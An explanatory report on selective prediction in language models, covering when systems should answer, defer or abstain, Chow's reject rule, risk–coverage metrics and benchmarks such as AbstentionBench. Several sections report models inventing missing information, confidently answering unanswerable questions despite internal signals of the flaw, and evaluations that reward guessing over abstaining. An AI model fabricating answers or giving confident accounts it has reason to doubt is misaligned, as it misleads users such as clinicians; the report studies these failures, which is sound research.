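# Selective prediction in language models: when to answer, defer or abstain, and how to find the faulty step

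## What does it mean for a language model to accept, defer or abstain?

In selective prediction, a system may decline to give an output on some inputs. An ordinary classifier labels every input, and an ordinary chatbot replies to every message. A selective system can also hand the case to a reviewer or give no answer. If most of the outputs it withholds are wrong, the ones it releases will be right more often. The idea is decades older than language models and began with machines that read printed characters.

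Selective prediction is more pressing for language models because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. It is also more complicated, because a character reader picks one label out of a few dozen, while a language model writes free text, sometimes after hundreds of intermediate steps, and can decline in many ways.

### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a model that, given the text "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and the rest to less likely words. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a marker that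 ends the answer.

The software can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides illustrate both with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with the capital of France, while unrestricted sampling, in a deliberately silly example, ends in "accordion Tuesday gravel". A setting called the temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities can also be read directly, but they apply to wording, so a model may split its probability between two phrasings of the same correct fact.

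A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers can read and change these numbers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Qwen3-4B also has a "thinking mode", in which it writes out reasoning steps before the final answer. It generates each new token from the text so far, including any mistakes in earlier steps.

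A language model first learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Developers then refine it in a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to this stage. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score for "I don't know" therefore strongly affects how often the model abstains.

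An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model generates a command, such as a database search, a program executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A trajectory is the step-by-step log of such a run. A judge is a language model that grades or labels another model's output, or locates errors in it.

### One patient record, four outcomes

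Suppose a hospital uses a model to read patient records and fill in one field on a form: which blood thinner, if any, the patient takes. The first record lists warfarin, with a dose and last week's date. The system *accepts* the model's output, meaning that it enters "warfarin" without anyone checking it.

The second record lists warfarin on the admission sheet, but in a later note a doctor considers "holding" (pausing) it. The model's best answer is still "warfarin", but the system *defers* by sending the case to a pharmacist before anything is entered on the form. The reviewer can also be another model. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small specialised model classifies clinical notes and passes the ones it will probably get wrong to a large language model.

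The medication pages are missing from the third record. Any drug name would be a guess, so the system leaves the field empty and notes why. To *abstain* is to give no answer because any answer would probably be wrong or because the question has none. Unlike an abstention, a deferral takes up someone's time and normally ends in an answer.

Those two grounds for abstaining differ in whether a person with the same record could answer. With the medication pages missing, a pharmacist would be just as stuck as the model. But if the record is complete and names the drug by a local abbreviation the model never met in training, any nurse on the ward could answer. A better model would help with the abbreviation but not with the missing pages. In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish unanswerable questions, which humans can't answer either, from selective prediction,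 which deals with the model's own uncertainty.

Finally, suppose someone with no right to see the record asks the model to recite it. The model *refuses* if it could recite the record but declines because a policy forbids it. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes "safety refusal" from "epistemic abstention", which arises from uncertainty, insufficient evidence or an invalid premise.

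Itai and colleagues built pairs of questions that differ only in the thing that ought to stop the model. Their examples, slightly shortened, look like this:

| Reason to hold back | Version with the problem | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented novel) | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? |
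| Policy | How to pick a front-door lock | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

The middle row shows how hard the categories are to separate. Nobody wrote *Starlight Reverie*, so the question arguably has no answer, yet Itai and colleagues classify it under the limits of the model's knowledge. A model may be unable to distinguish a novel that does not exist from one that is absent from its training text.

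The reasons for withholding an answer also overlap inside the network. When Itai and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's hidden states in the direction associated with one kind of withholding, the other kinds became more or less frequent too. Lim and colleagues likewise found that abstention and refusal are distinct, but that suppressing abstention can weaken refusal. The two still produce different replies. Lim and colleagues asked a Llama model who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra). When pushed towards refusal, the model replied "I can't provide information on that." When pushed towards abstention, it replied that there was no record of any such person, which is false and shows that an abstention can be a mistake.

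Models decline in many ways, so researchers usually use a judge to count abstentions. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints the judge prompts from AbstentionBench, a set of questions for testing abstention. The first prompt gives the judge the question, reference answers and the model's answer, and asks for "Yes" if the model abstained or "No" otherwise. The second asks for "correct" or "incorrect" on questions that have answers. The first prompt also includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, which seems risky to show the judge.

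Under the fuller instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a reply abstains if it says "I don't know" or points out a flaw in the question. A direct answer without enough caveats is not an abstention. These criteria don't settle how to classify a reply that disputes the question and then answers it anyway. Lim and colleagues found many such replies and had their judge record separately whether each reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer.

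### Inside the model or outside it

In one design, the model itself decides whether to answer, and it abstains by generating "I don't know" the way it generates any other text. In another, the model always answers, and a separate decision layer (a rule or a second model) determines what happens to the answer.

The decision layer usually uses a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. It accepts the output if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise defers or abstains. For a classifier, the simplest score is the probability of the top label. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the film review "I enjoyed movies" gets the label "positive", while "I enjoyed movies before watching this" gets a low score and no label.

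The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the inside design an integrated rejector. Training can then tune answering and declining together, which may improve both, but developers need detailed knowledge of the model and perhaps a new training method. The outside design has two versions. A dependent rejector uses the model's output and can be added to an existing model, but it is only as good as its confidence score. A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the model, so it has no access to the answer. This saves computation, but in practice it catches little except inputs unlike the training data. It might catch the local drug abbreviation, but it would probably miss the doctor's remark about "holding" warfarin, because the wording is ordinary and the difficulty lies in what it implies.

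*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports results for a system with and without an outside verification layer. When the system accepted every prediction, 71.5% were right. With the layer, it accepted 72.3% of predictions, and 84.4% of those were right. In this field, *coverage* is the share of all cases that the system accepts, here 72.3%, and *risk* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 15.6%. The layer concentrated errors among the predictions sent for review, but the figures imply that about 38% of those predictions were right and needed no correction.

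Another weakness of the inside design is that the model may never abstain. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared language models with physicians as graders of clinical answers, and both were allowed to abstain. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose grades came closest to the physicians' never abstained, so nothing in their output showed which grades to recheck. Their probabilities or hidden states may well have contained usable uncertainty, which an outside layer could have looked for.

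### Scores that rank and scores that are calibrated

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. It *ranks* well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is *calibrated* if the scores equal the observed frequency of being right, so that of all answers scored 0.8, about 80% are correct. Neither property guarantees the other:

- Four answers score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.975 removes both errors, but scores averaging over 0.97 go with answers that are right half the time.
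- A model is right on 70% of questions and attaches 0.70 to every answer. The score is perfectly calibrated, and no threshold can separate a single wrong answer from a right one.

At a given coverage, the ranking of the scores determines which cases to accept. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with temperature scaling, a common calibration technique that raises or lowers a model's confidence on all examples at once without changing their order. Calibration matters when somebody uses the score as a probability, as in a rule to accept only answers that are at least 95% likely to be right. If the score only ranks cases, the hospital needs a batch of labelled records to find the threshold that meets that standard.

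Calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones can even move in opposite directions as models improve. Xin and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer language model, with an older kind of network, the LSTM, on deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question. By their figures, the LSTM gave a randomly chosen wrong prediction higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 38% of the time, compared with about 15% for BERT. BERT was also much more accurate, so accuracy and ranking improved together here. Earlier research had found that sophisticated networks tend to be more overconfident, and so worse calibrated, than simple ones.

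### From smudged print to chatbots

The reject option comes from character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. As restated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the rule rejects a case when the probability of its most likely label falls below a set threshold. Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known, which they never are in practice. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption, adopted the term "selective classification" and studied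 which combinations of risk and coverage a system can reach after learning from a limited sample. They proved that, for some problems, a simple linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every case, even when the data are noise-free. Language processing researchers took up the subject late, and in 2021 Xin and colleagues wrote that selective prediction had "rarely been examined" in the field.

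*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), sorts the reasons for abstaining into three perspectives. The *query* may be ambiguous, incomplete or about something no one could know. The *model* may lack the knowledge to answer reliably. Answering may also conflict with *human values*, because the query or the response would compromise safety, privacy or fairness, or because the user asks for the model's personal opinions. The pairs of Itai and colleagues follow this scheme. The scheme is broader than the everyday sense of abstaining because it includes policy refusals. It also allows for partial abstention, as when a model writes that it cannot answer but still gives a possible answer.

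Wen and colleagues also propose combining the perspectives by scoring each case from 0 to 1 on how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all three are 1. For cases in between, the designer chooses a rule, perhaps a weighted average or a threshold.

### What kind of failure, and where it began

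That combined score determines whether the system gives an answer, but it doesn't record the reason, and the right next step depends on that reason. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) object to a bare "abstain" in medicine because it merges cases that one more piece of information might settle with cases that need a clinician. They built 200 clinical situations from 50 synthetic patients by revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence. Three models could each diagnose, ask for one more item or defer, and at least two of them chose differently in 137 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of the situations where it already had all the evidence, though it wasn't told that nothing was left. A log that recorded only "decide" and "abstain" could not distinguish those futile requests from sensible referrals to a doctor. The two call for different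 repairs, which is why researchers want to sort failures into types.

The other gap is that a score on the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Say the hospital's model writes twenty reasoning steps about the second patient, misreads "holding" as "continuing" in the fourth, and reasons correctly from there to "warfarin". A low score may keep the answer off the form, but the pharmacist still has to reread the whole record to find the error. The search is longer with an agent, because the error might be a database query for the wrong patient, thirty actions before the answer. A reviewer who knows the first faulty step can start there.

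## When is withholding an answer better than giving it, and how is that scored?

The hospital has to decide how sure its model must be before "warfarin" goes onto the form unchecked. That depends on how much worse a wrong entry is than an empty one. A wrong drug could lead to a dangerous bleed, while an empty field means somebody has to phone the patient's family doctor. The system should answer almost every time if an empty field is nearly as bad as a wrong one, but only when it is almost certain to be right if an empty field causes almost no trouble.

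### Chow's rule, and what a reviewer changes

Let an error cost L, let abstaining cost a, and let a right answer cost nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average. Abstaining costs a whatever p is. So accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < a, or equivalently p > 1 − a/L.

This is Chow's 1970 reject rule, written in terms of penalties. The threshold depends only on their ratio. With L = 100 for an error and a = 20 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.80, and it stays at 0.80 if both penalties double. If the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for an error, the threshold drops to zero and the system should always answer.

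The system can also defer a case to a reviewer, who charges a fee k and errs with probability e. Deferring costs k + eL on average, because the hospital always pays the fee and also bears the cost L of an error when the reviewer is wrong. The system should pick the option with the lowest expected cost, so it accepts when p > 1 − m/L, where m is the smaller of a and k + eL. Otherwise, it abstains if a is smaller and defers if k + eL is smaller.

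With L = 100 and a = 20 as before, and a deferral fee of 5, deferring to a pharmacist who errs on 10% of cases has an expected loss of 5 + 10 = 15. That is less than the loss of 20 from leaving the field empty, so the system accepts answers with confidence above 0.85 and defers the rest. If the reviewer errs on 30% of cases, deferring has an expected loss of 35, so the system accepts answers above 0.80 and abstains on the rest. The better option switches from deferring to abstaining at an error rate of e = 0.15, where both have an expected loss of 20.

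An answer with p = 0.82 has an expected loss of 18. The system should defer it if the reviewer is the careful pharmacist, and accept it if the reviewer errs 30% of the time. So the model decides fewer cases alone when the reviewer is better.

The system needs both deferral and abstention only when e varies from case to case, as it does on a real ward. If the medication pages are missing, the pharmacist is guessing too, so e might be 0.9. The penalty for deferring is then 95, and the system should leave the field empty. If the difficulty is a local drug abbreviation, e might be 0.02, and the penalty for deferring is only 7.

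All of this takes p to be a true probability, so the rule needs calibrated scores.

### Ten answers

Suppose the model fills in the field for ten patients and a pharmacist later marks every answer:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

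Coverage and risk both change with the threshold. The last column below gives the total cost with L = 100, a = 20 and no reviewer.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 140 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 200 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14.3% | 160 |
| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 400 |

Raising the threshold can increase risk. Here, moving it from 0.65 to 0.80 raises risk from 14.3% to 20%, because it removes two correct answers, at 0.70 and 0.75, and keeps the error at 0.85. That error is now one of five accepted answers instead of one of seven. Risk falls only if the removed answers have a higher error rate than the accepted set had before. If the scores were true probabilities and the sample were very large, each increase in the threshold would remove the answers most likely to be wrong, and risk would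 fall steadily. With few cases, or a score that ranks answers poorly, risk can rise at some thresholds.

Chow's threshold of 0.80 has the highest total penalty of the three. This isn't evidence against the rule, because an answer with an 85% chance of being right is wrong about one time in seven, and this batch happened to contain one that was wrong. But a hospital that tuned its threshold on these ten patients would be fitting it to chance results.

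The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Researchers usually compare whole curves by the area under the curve (AURC), where lower is better. For ten answers, the AURC is roughly the average risk over the ten possible cut-offs. The risks are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, with a mean of about 0.149.

Another common metric, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.85 outranks the right ones at 0.75 and 0.70, and the other 22 pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

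AUROC doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model also gave ten absurd answers, each with a confidence of 0.05. Its accuracy would fall from 60% to 30%, but its AUROC would rise to 82/84, or about 0.98, because the low confidence ranks them below every correct answer.

### Comparing systems that answer different amounts

Many papers report one number for a model that can abstain, which can mislead because the choice of number can change which model looks better. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks better when measured by the share of all questions answered wrongly (0.05% against 8%), but the second looks better when measured by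 the share answered correctly (4.95% against 72%).

Neither number shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The bold model might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. And a model can reduce the share of questions it answers wrongly even by withholding answers at random.

Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions has to put a value on abstaining. An abstention counts the same as a wrong answer under accuracy, the same as a right answer under the rate of wrong answers, and halfway between under accuracy minus that rate. Chow's costs at least make this value explicit. With an error cost of L = 100 and an abstention cost of a = 20, the cautious model's total per hundred questions is 1,905 and the bold model's is 1,200. The cautious model has the lower total only when an abstention costs less than about 10.6% as much as an error.

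That settles which model to use as it stands, but finding out which one *abstains* better requires comparing them at matched coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of questions. A system with an adjustable threshold has a risk–coverage curve, while a model that has learned to abstain usually has one fixed coverage. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold until the adjustable system's coverage matches the other model's, then compare their risks.

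They also separate two ways of getting a lower risk at a given coverage c. If r₀ is the error rate before any abstention, then

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, as a share of accepted answers. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. A threshold changes no answers, so G_ans is zero in the ten-answer example. At 50% coverage, three of the five withheld answers were wrong, and the formula gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, or 20%. At 70% coverage, all three withheld answers were wrong, and the formula gives 14.3%. Without this split, a method that only teaches the model more facts can look like one that teaches it when to withhold an answer.

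### What is wrong with AURC

In the ten-answer example, the wrong answer at 0.85 contributes about 0.085 of the total AURC of 0.149, which is more than half. It counts towards the risk at six of the ten cut-offs, and it adds the most where the fewest answers are included. If it had been ranked first, it would have contributed 0.293.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They show that AURC can give a better score to a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking. This happened in a standard image-recognition test, where a handful of confident errors decided the comparison, although the losing system made 446 errors in all. The images behind those confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the system scored worse partly because of mistakes in the test's labels.

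Their replacement, the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk–coverage curve), divides the number of accepted errors by *all* cases instead of by accepted cases. In the example this generalised risk is 0 at 30% coverage, 10% at both 50% and 70%, and 40% at full coverage. It can't fall as coverage grows. The area follows from accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)².

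For the ten answers this is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. Random scores would give 0.20 on average and a perfect ranking 0.08, so the model's scores achieve most of the possible improvement over random ones. Moving the error at 0.85 to the top of the list would raise its contribution from 0.055 to 0.095, a much smaller increase than under AURC. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, changing the metric changed the top three on five of them.

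Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, argue that area metrics mix up the quality of a model with the quality of its confidence scores. In their example, a model that is right on six of ten cases and another that is right on nine both get about 0.86 on an area metric that is related to AURC but for which higher is better. Random confidence scores would have given the weaker model 0.64 and the stronger one 0.91, so the metric doesn't show that the weaker model's confidence scores are useful while the stronger model's are worse than random.

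The proposed "refinement" metric is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that the scores put in the correct order. It is 0.71 for the weaker model and 0.22 for the stronger one. Except for ties, refinement is the same as AUROC, and for the ten answers it is again 22/24.

These proposals suit different decisions. Refinement is suited to choosing between confidence scores for a fixed model, and AUGRC to choosing between whole systems before anyone knows the threshold. A hospital that already knows it can review 30% of its records needs neither. It should look at the risk at 70% coverage, and Traub and colleagues keep the ordinary definition of risk for this use.

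### Tests that reward guessing

Scoring also affects how developers build models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making things up partly because the usual tests reward them for it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its argument with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The paper proves a rough lower limit on errors in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain on those questions.

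On most tests, though, guessing scores better than abstaining. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess with any chance p of being right earns p on average. In Chow's terms, the test penalizes an abstention as much as an error, and the threshold for answering is zero. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, though it might still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

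Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer aiming to maximize accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

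Their remedy is to pick a threshold t, write it into the question, and take t/(1 − t) points off for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 0.75. Giving t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive. The 2026 paper uses this form because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

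Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. The newer parts of the proposal are to state the penalty and to include it in the main tests that developers already compete on. If the penalty is hidden, no single model is best, because the right amount of caution depends on a value the model isn't given. Stating it lets the same model guess freely at t = 0 and abstain more often at t = 0.9.

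### Objections to stated thresholds

Models often ignore the stated threshold, t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions and found that they responded to the prompt's wording but hardly at all to t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

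On average, the models barely followed the threshold even when Moon told them how likely they were to be right. On 50 questions, each model saw its own answer, the probability that it was right and the threshold, and had to choose whether to give the answer. The average score was 0.037, where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

Larger models have trouble too. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 frontier models rarely abstained at any stated penalty from 1 to 100 points, and as the penalty rose, their expected scores soon fell below what a model would get by abstaining on everything. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same pattern, and telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference. According to Moon, the four models in Kalai and colleagues' study did abstain more as t rose, but at 0.75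 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

These results are strong evidence against using a stated threshold to control an existing model. They are weaker evidence against the proposal itself, which is about what developers should train for. A model trained mostly to do well with a threshold of zero will probably do badly when the threshold changes, and a good test should expose this. But training may not be an easy fix. When Moon trained one small model on decisions at particular thresholds, the model didn't follow new thresholds consistently.

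The mathematics shows that guessing maximises the score, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers' pursuit of that score. Even OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the argument, states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues admit other limits. They call their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because they count a small slip the same as a dangerous falsehood and have no category for a hedged answer. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Overstating how many people a lift can carry is worse than understating it, and no single t can reflect that difference. Many tests use a language model as judge, which may mark a confident bluff as correct.

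On a leaderboard, a high threshold can also make a model that answers many questions accurately look nearly equal to one that never answers. Moon shows that when abstaining earns t points, a model's gain over always abstaining is coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t). At t = 0.9, a model that answers half the questions with 98% accuracy scores 0.94, and one that never answers scores 0.90.

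### How far a real system falls short of an ideal one

An ideal selective classifier would accept all its right answers before any wrong one. With an overall accuracy of 60%, it would make no errors up to 60% coverage. Above that, it would have to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 0.6 divided by the coverage. The ten-answer system matches this ideal at 30% and 70% coverage. At 50%, it is right on 80% of accepted answers, compared with 100% for the ideal, a gap of 20 points. The average gap over the ten cut-offs, called the excess AURC, is about 0.037.

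Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace this gap to five sources. The hospital examples here are illustrations:

| Source of error | At the hospital | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the task | Two identical records, but only one patient takes warfarin | Repeated or cleaner labels, if the labels are at fault |
| A model too weak for the task | The model can't follow a changing dose schedule | A more capable model |
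| Bad ranking | A wrong answer scores 0.85 and a right one 0.70 | A better confidence score |
| Too few test cases | The hospital sets its threshold on ten patients | More labelled cases |
| Imperfect training or changed data | Records arrive from another hospital | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

We can't tell from one case what to blame for the wrong answer at 0.85. Its score may have been too high, which is a ranking error, or the record may have been ambiguous, in which case 0.85 was a fair score and the answer happened to be wrong.

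The five terms of the budget also add up only to an upper limit on the gap, and Rabanser and Papernot note that the terms interact, since a stronger model often ranks its answers better too. Their printed formula for the weak-model term is also faulty, because in a task with labels 0 and 1 it gives zero whenever the classifier outputs 1, even if 1 is almost always wrong. The five sources are sound as a checklist, but the total of the printed terms is unreliable.

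Recalibrating the scores without reordering the cases doesn't change the gap. Temperature scaling mostly preserves the order, but it can slightly reorder cases when there are more than two possible labels, although the earlier account by Xin and colleagues treats the order as fixed. When Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on three image classifiers, it made the scores much better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because the average put the cases in a different order.

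Rabanser and Papernot's main experiments use artificial data and images, with only a preliminary look at language models, and they treat every error as equally serious. The results are still a warning for a hospital whose data changes. As the researchers altered the test images more severely, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal, and the classifiers gave confident wrong answers where they should have abstained.

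## How often do current models answer when they should abstain?

Without a decision layer, a language model abstains only when its training and prompt lead it to. How often that happens depends heavily on the question. Models tend to abstain when a question is well known to have no known answer, but to answer when a question is missing a detail. On ordinary factual questions, some of the leading models of late 2026 rarely give a wrong answer when they lack the right one, while others do so more than half the time.

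### Questions that nobody can answer as asked

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, ran the broadest test of unanswerable questions, with 20 models and 20 sets of questions. They started from 82 existing datasets and kept those where abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. The result contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They fall into six overlapping kinds (the dog example comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations):

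| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown answer | How many letters did Shakespeare write in his life? |
| False premise | In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Outdated knowledge | Who won yesterday's match? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to read a teenager's diary? |
| Missing context | My dog's dose is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? |
| Unclear intent | When did the war end? |

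Kirichenko and colleagues also made unanswerable versions of well-known maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a baker who makes 40 rolls and sells 25 would become "How many are left?"

The judge, a small language model called Llama 3.1 8B, could count caveats, partial answers and remarks about what the question lacks as abstaining. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little. The main score is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

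Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers are famously unknown, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. The MediQ result is worrying for the hospital, whose third record has no medication pages. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) abstained about equally well on average. But when Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when to abstain, recall rose without many more mistaken abstentions.

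Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and the other was s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, the subjects their extra training had targeted, and often invented information missing from the questions. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell.

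Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward used in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training rewards right answers but gives the model little reason to abstain. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, fits this explanation because it abstained less after the stage that used such rewards. However, the 24% figure comes from two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

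AbstentionBench also tested older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. The benchmark is good evidence that more accurate models are not automatically better at abstaining, but its scores are of little use for predicting how well a model that a hospital bought today would abstain.

### Unsolvable problems and the model's hidden states

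Slightly newer models did better on UMWP, a collection of maths word problems that is one of AbstentionBench's 20 datasets. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open reasoning models on it. The share of unanswerable problems on which they abstained ranged from 31% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output to 82% for Qwen3-14B. These figures aren't comparable with AbstentionBench's, because the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. But all five got the same prompt, so the spread shows that reasoning models don't all abstain badly.

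The same five models abstained less often on harder problems. Liu and colleagues also tested them on SUM, a dataset of competition-style problems made unanswerable by changes such as deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of these, even though they were explicitly invited to say "I don't know".

The models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model made up the missing information, in one case a $9.99 handling charge, and produced a complete solution. At other times it kept reasoning without making progress until it reached the 10,000-token limit, often after stating that the problem lacked information. For example, if a problem asked for the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 without defining ⊗, the model would write that the definition was missing, then consider whether the operation was associative, and so on.

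To test whether the models had detected the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model's reasoning had become repetitive, it could correctly answer "I don't know". The rate was lower in cases where the model had invented a solution, but it rose with model size. Liu and colleagues then asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence, because the request reveals that the problem is flawed.

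They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on 2,000 pairs of problems to separate answerable from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models, so their activations contained information about whether a problem was solvable even when the final answer didn't reflect it.

The paper's title calls this erring "knowingly", which seems too strong. A probe can succeed by picking up traces of phrases the model has just written, such as "the problem doesn't specify", and a model can write such a phrase without having reached a settled conclusion. Liu and colleagues' measurements support a milder claim. When they interrupted a model that later failed to abstain, it gave "I don't know" less often and with lower probability than a model that later abstained. The signal was present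 but weaker in the failures, though it may still be strong enough for someone building an outside decision layer.

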